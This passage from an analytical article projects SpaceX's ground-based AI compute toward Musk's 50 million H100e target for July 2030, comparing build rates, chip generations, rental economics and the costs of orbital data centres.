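If rents halved, SpaceX could still cover its costs by renting out nearly three quarters of the new chips. But SemiAnalysis assumed that it would earn money on only half of them and use the rest for Grok and Cursor. At the halved rents, SpaceX would then receive $100 billion a year against costs of $145 billion, and would need another $45 billion from elsewhere.

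Lower rents would also slow the expansion. If SpaceX added the 10 GW evenly over 2027 and rented out half of it, the new chips would bring in about $100 billion that year at the original price but only $50 billion at half price. SpaceX would need another lease as large as Apollo's to replace the lost $50 billion, and the chips it offered as collateral would be worth less.

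## Projecting the fleet to July 2030

Musk's target of 50 million H100e is due in July 2030, two and a half years after his deadline for 13 GW. SpaceX has given no figure for its ground-based compute beyond 2027, so projecting the fleet requires assumptions about how fast the company will build and which chips it will install.

### Three rates of building

In the slow path, SpaceX keeps building at its recent pace. Nameplate compute was 0.6 GW at the end of September 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and 1.7 GW a year later. Adding 1.1 GW a year gives 2.0 GW at the end of 2026 and 5.8 GW in mid-2030. This is pessimistic, since SpaceX expected to be close to 2 GW by the end of October.

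The middle path follows Morgan Stanley's July 2026 forecast, which NextBigFuture reports as 2 GW at the end of 2026, about 8 GW in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030. If these are all year-end figures and SpaceX adds capacity at a steady rate, it will have about 14 GW in July 2030, when the H100e target is due.

The fast path uses SpaceX's own figures of 3 GW at the end of 2026 and 13 GW a year later. In one version, capacity then stays at 13 GW, and in the other it grows by 10 GW a year.

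Other outside forecasts for the end of 2027 fall between the middle and fast paths. In August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected about 10 GW. Morgan Stanley now expects just over 8 GW, a level it had forecast in July for a year later, according to 中金在线's *大行评级｜大摩：SpaceX正度过新云高峰迈向机器人与太空基建，维持“增持”评级* (2026). The bank says that figure depends on the supply of chips, power and finance, and expects SpaceX to raise about $120 billion in 2027. Both forecasts fit the 7.5 to 10 GW that the evidence on chips and power supports. The middle path still uses Morgan Stanley's July figures because they run to 2030.

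NextBigFuture calculates that Morgan Stanley's July forecast implies less than $12 billion of AI revenue per gigawatt in 2030, too little for SpaceX to cover the cost of Rubin chips bought at today's prices. For the forecast to hold, chips would have to get cheaper or be put to more profitable uses. NextBigFuture also lists 6.5 GW of gas turbines on order and 2 GW installed. Together they would power 5.7 to 7.1 GW of compute, so reaching even 8 GW would require more turbine orders or grid power.

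### Which chips SpaceX installs

The Rubins that SpaceX is leasing through Apollo should start arriving in the first half of 2027, so the projection assumes that a quarter of that year's additions are still Blackwells. It also assumes that Nvidia releases Rubin's successor in late 2028, two years after Rubin, and that a quarter of the 2029 additions are still Rubins.

The speed of Rubin's successor is a guess. H100e per gigawatt rose by a factor of about 1.5 from the H100 to Blackwell and 2.2 from Blackwell to Rubin, and the projection assumes the average, 1.8, for the next step. That may be too high, because much of Rubin's gain came from its wider circuits, a change Nvidia may not be able to repeat.

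| Installed | Chips | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | Mostly Blackwell, some H100s and H200s | 1.1 million |
| 2027 | One quarter Blackwell, three quarters Rubin | 2.2 million |
| 2028 | Rubin | 2.6 million |
| 2029 | One quarter Rubin, three quarters successor | 4.2 million |
| First half of 2030 | Successor | 4.7 million |

These figures use dense 8-bit speed and treat nameplate compute as IT power. The Rubin figure is the middle of the range for its two power settings. Multiplying each year's new gigawatts by the figure for that year, and retiring nothing, gives these totals:

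| Path | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, GW | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Slow, million H100e | 2 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| Middle, GW | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Middle, million H100e | 2 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 43 |
| SpaceX's target, then no growth, GW | 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| SpaceX's target, then no growth, million H100e | 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
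| SpaceX's target, then 10 GW a year, GW | 3 | 13 | 23 | 33 | 38 |
| SpaceX's target, then 10 GW a year, million H100e | 3 | 25 | 51 | 93 | 117 |

Only the last path reaches 50 million by July 2030, and it gets there a year and a half early, in December 2028. The middle path is 7 million short at the deadline and would pass 50 million in late November 2030. On the slow path, SpaceX gets less than a third of the way to 50 million by the deadline.

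If SpaceX met the 2027 target and then stopped, it would have only half of the 50 million, because it would have filled its sites with Blackwells and Rubins before better chips came out.

### Break-even figures

A simpler test is to divide the target of 50 million H100e by the fleet's power capacity, which gives the average compute it would need per gigawatt. A 16 GW fleet would need about 3.1 million H100e per gigawatt, and a 13 GW fleet about 3.8 million. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million per gigawatt today. The middle path reaches 14 GW by the deadline and would need 3.6 million per gigawatt. The slow path reaches 5.8 GW and would need 8.6 million, more than three times what Rubin offers.

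Rubin provides 2.3 to 2.8 million H100e per gigawatt, so neither 13 nor 16 GW would be enough even if SpaceX replaced every older chip and used only Rubins. Keeping the older chips lowers the average. If SpaceX starts 2027 with 2 GW and 2.1 million H100e, the next 14 GW have to average 3.4 million per gigawatt. For a 13 GW fleet that starts from 3 GW, the other 10 GW have to average 4.7 million, the figure assumed here for chips that Nvidia won't sell until late 2028. But SpaceX plans to install those 10 GW in 2027.

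### What moves the answer most

The pace of building after 2027 matters most. SpaceX could miss its 2027 target badly and still reach 50 million H100e if it then built steadily. The table shows how many gigawatts it would have to add each year from the start of 2028 to mid-2030.

| Fleet at the end of 2027 | Needed per year, with a successor to Rubin | Needed per year, with Rubins only |
|---|---|---|
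| 3.1 GW (slow path) | 5.0 GW | 7.0 GW |
| 8 GW (Morgan Stanley, November) | 3.8 GW | 5.3 GW |
| 13 GW (SpaceX's target) | 2.7 GW | 3.8 GW |

The cases differ by nearly 10 GW at the end of 2027, but the capacity that must be added each year after that differs by only 2 to 3 GW. Even the hardest case requires adding 7 GW a year, which is less than SpaceX says it will add in 2027 but more than six times what it added in the year to September 2026.

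If SpaceX started from Morgan Stanley's newer figure of 8 GW and added 4 GW a year, the rate the bank's July forecast implies for 2029 and 2030, it would have about 52 million H100e in July 2030. But if the bank still expects 16 GW at the end of 2030, the July 2030 total would be about 40 million, slightly less than on the middle path because SpaceX would have bought more of its chips early.

The other assumptions matter too. The next table changes one at a time on the middle path.

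| Change to the middle path | H100e in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 43 million |
| Nameplate compute leaves out the switches | 49 million |
| Morgan Stanley's gigawatts include cooling and losses | 31 million |
| No successor to Rubin by mid-2030 | 32 million |
| Strict 16-bit count | About 20 million |
| SpaceX retires all its pre-2027 chips and leaves the space empty | 41 million |
| SpaceX replaces those chips with Rubin's successor | 50 million |

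The choice of number format has the largest effect in this table. Depending on the format, the same fleet could reach 85% or 40% of Musk's target.

Epoch AI's June figures for Colossus 2 give a ratio of 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, or 1.34 million if the switches are left out. Morgan Stanley's figures are probably nameplate compute, since the bank compares them directly with Musk's 13 GW. If they include cooling, the compute estimated from them would be much lower.

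SpaceX's oldest H100s will be nearly six years old in July 2030, but retiring its older chips would barely reduce its total compute, because everything it installs before 2027 amounts to only 2 to 3 million H100e. Replacing those chips could even increase the total, since the newest chips would provide over four times as much compute for the same power. But SpaceX would have to buy about 2 GW of extra chips, and it would lose whatever rent the old ones still earned.

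### Why Musk wants to compute in orbit

Musk's larger predictions need far more power than any of these paths provide. Even with the chips assumed for 2030, one billion H100e would take more than 200 GW. He expects to get that power in space. In February 2026 he predicted that within five years SpaceX would be launching more AI compute each year than the total on Earth, at "a few hundred gigawatts per year" (quoted in *To Boldly Go*, a SemiAnalysis study by Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). In its prospectus, SpaceX sets a goal of 100 GW a year "over time", with no date.

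Orbit is attractive because it gets more sunlight. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night is almost never in the Earth's shadow. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast wrote in notes for an interview with Musk that sunlight there is about 40% stronger than on the ground. Solar panels in orbit also produce close to their peak output all the time, whereas panels on Earth average about a quarter of it. The satellite needs no grid connection or turbine, and only a small battery.

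However, according to the podcast's notes, energy makes up only about 15% of a data centre's total cost, while chips make up about 70%. Free power could therefore save only a modest amount, and SpaceX would still have to buy the chips and launch them.

Musk replies that cost is secondary because nobody can build power plants on Earth fast enough. According to the notes, solar panels with an average output of a terawatt, about twice average US electricity use, would cover roughly 1% of the country, and making enough chips to use that power would be much harder than making the panels. Nishball and colleagues agree that chip production is the tighter limit for the next few years, and that limit applies equally in orbit.

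### The satellite plan

SpaceX's first AI satellite carries a computing load of up to 150 kilowatts, and the company plans to build it at Gigasat, a factory in Texas (IT之家, *摩根士丹利预估2031年SpaceX轨道AI算力每年每瓦6.5美元*, 2026). The satellites, named Starmind, will carry a modified version of Nvidia's 72-GPU Rubin rack. Nvidia announced their computing platform on 1 December (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

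SpaceX wants the factory to produce 1 GW of satellites a year by late 2027, or about 6,700 satellites at 150 kilowatts each. But Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026) also dates the first launch to late 2027. Mass-producing a satellite before testing one in orbit would be risky, even for SpaceX, with its experience of building Starlinks.

The company has also asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites. The FCC has opened the proposal for public comment but has not authorised it, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). A million satellites of this size would total 150 GW, less than Musk predicts SpaceX will launch in a single year.

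### When orbit might be as cheap as the ground

Nishball and colleagues compared the cost of running 16 B300 GPUs in orbit and on the ground with 2026 technology. The satellite version would cost $4.1 million up front, including $1.6 million for launch, compared with $1.4 million on the ground. They also expect the orbiting data centre to last five years, compared with 15 for a building. Each GPU-hour would therefore cost $8.64 in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. Allowing for failed chips and interruptions from radiation raises those costs to $10.91 and $2.49, making orbit more than four times as expensive.

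Nishball and colleagues expect computing in orbit to cost the same as computing on the ground in the late 2030s or around 2040, if launches, solar panels and radiators all become much cheaper. By the early 2030s, orbit could be only about 30% more expensive. In a second scenario, which they name after Musk, orbit nearly matches the ground on cost by the early 2030s because ground sites have become scarce and Terafab has succeeded. They describe both scenarios as optimistic.

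Morgan Stanley was more hopeful in July, when it estimated that orbital compute would cost $6.50 per watt a year by 2031, slightly less than the $6.80 for a ground data centre with Blackwell chips. On SemiAnalysis's figures, today's cost before allowing for failures is about $40 per watt a year in orbit and $11 on the ground, so the orbital cost would have to fall by more than 80% in five years. In its November note, as 中金在线 summarises it, the bank was less precise and expected parity within the next ten years.

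### Cooling, launches and repairs

Cooling is harder in space than on the ground, because there is no air to carry heat away. A satellite has to radiate it, and each square metre of radiator emits

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

where *T* is the radiator's temperature in kelvin, *σ* is a physical constant and *ε* measures how well the surface emits heat. The podcast's notes assume radiators at about 60°C, which emit roughly 640 watts per square metre. A 150-kilowatt satellite would need about 235 square metres of them. The International Space Station has 325 square metres and can remove only 70 kilowatts, though its system is about 30 years old. Because temperature counts to the fourth power, chips that can run hotter would save a lot of radiator.

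The podcast's notes estimate 85 watts of compute per kilogram of satellite. SpaceX's Falcon rockets lift about 2,500 tons a year, enough for about 0.2 GW of compute. Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is still testing, is meant to carry 150 tons per launch, or roughly 10 MW of compute after rounding down. At that rate, 1 GW would take about 100 launches, and 100 GW a year would take more than one launch an hour.

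SpaceX made 35 launches in the third quarter of 2026, but only two were Starship test flights, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX三季度营收145.8亿美元超预期，AI算力租赁收入占比首次过半* (2026). In August, Musk said he expected at least one Starship flight a day within about a year, according to SpaceX's transcript. If all those flights carried AI satellites, SpaceX would launch 3 to 4 GW of them a year, but it also needs Starship for its new internet satellites.

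Repair may be the hardest problem to solve. On the ground, 3 to 6% of GPUs need a technician each year, according to Nishball and colleagues. Without repairs, 14 to 27% of a satellite's chips would fail over five years. Musk proposes running the chips on the ground first and discarding the ones that fail early. That should help, but the expensive chips would earn nothing while SpaceX tests, packs and launches them. Radiation looks less serious. Google's TPUs survived nearly three times the dose expected on a five-year mission before showing permanent damage.

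### How little the 2030 target depends on orbit

The highest outside forecast for orbital computing is 5 GW by 2028, from GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu. EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026) notes that Pu's figures for 10,000 racks add up to only 2.8 to 4 GW. The research newsletter FUNDA calls 1 GW by the end of 2028 an optimistic case, based on an unconfirmed order for 6,000 racks. At 72 Rubins each, those racks would provide 3.8 million H100e, about 8% of Musk's target. SpaceX says in its prospectus that nobody has proven orbital AI computing at commercial scale.

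If SpaceX met its factory goal and launched 1 GW a year from the start of 2028, it would have 2.5 GW in orbit by July 2030, after some 250 Starship launches. At FUNDA's ratio, that would be about 9 million H100e, enough to close the middle path's gap of 7 million. But the chips would come from the same Nvidia supply as those on the ground, so satellites would add to the total only if SpaceX had more chips than it could power on Earth. It plans to have more power on Earth than chips to use it. About 1.6 GW of Rubin's successor in an ordinary data centre would close the same gap.
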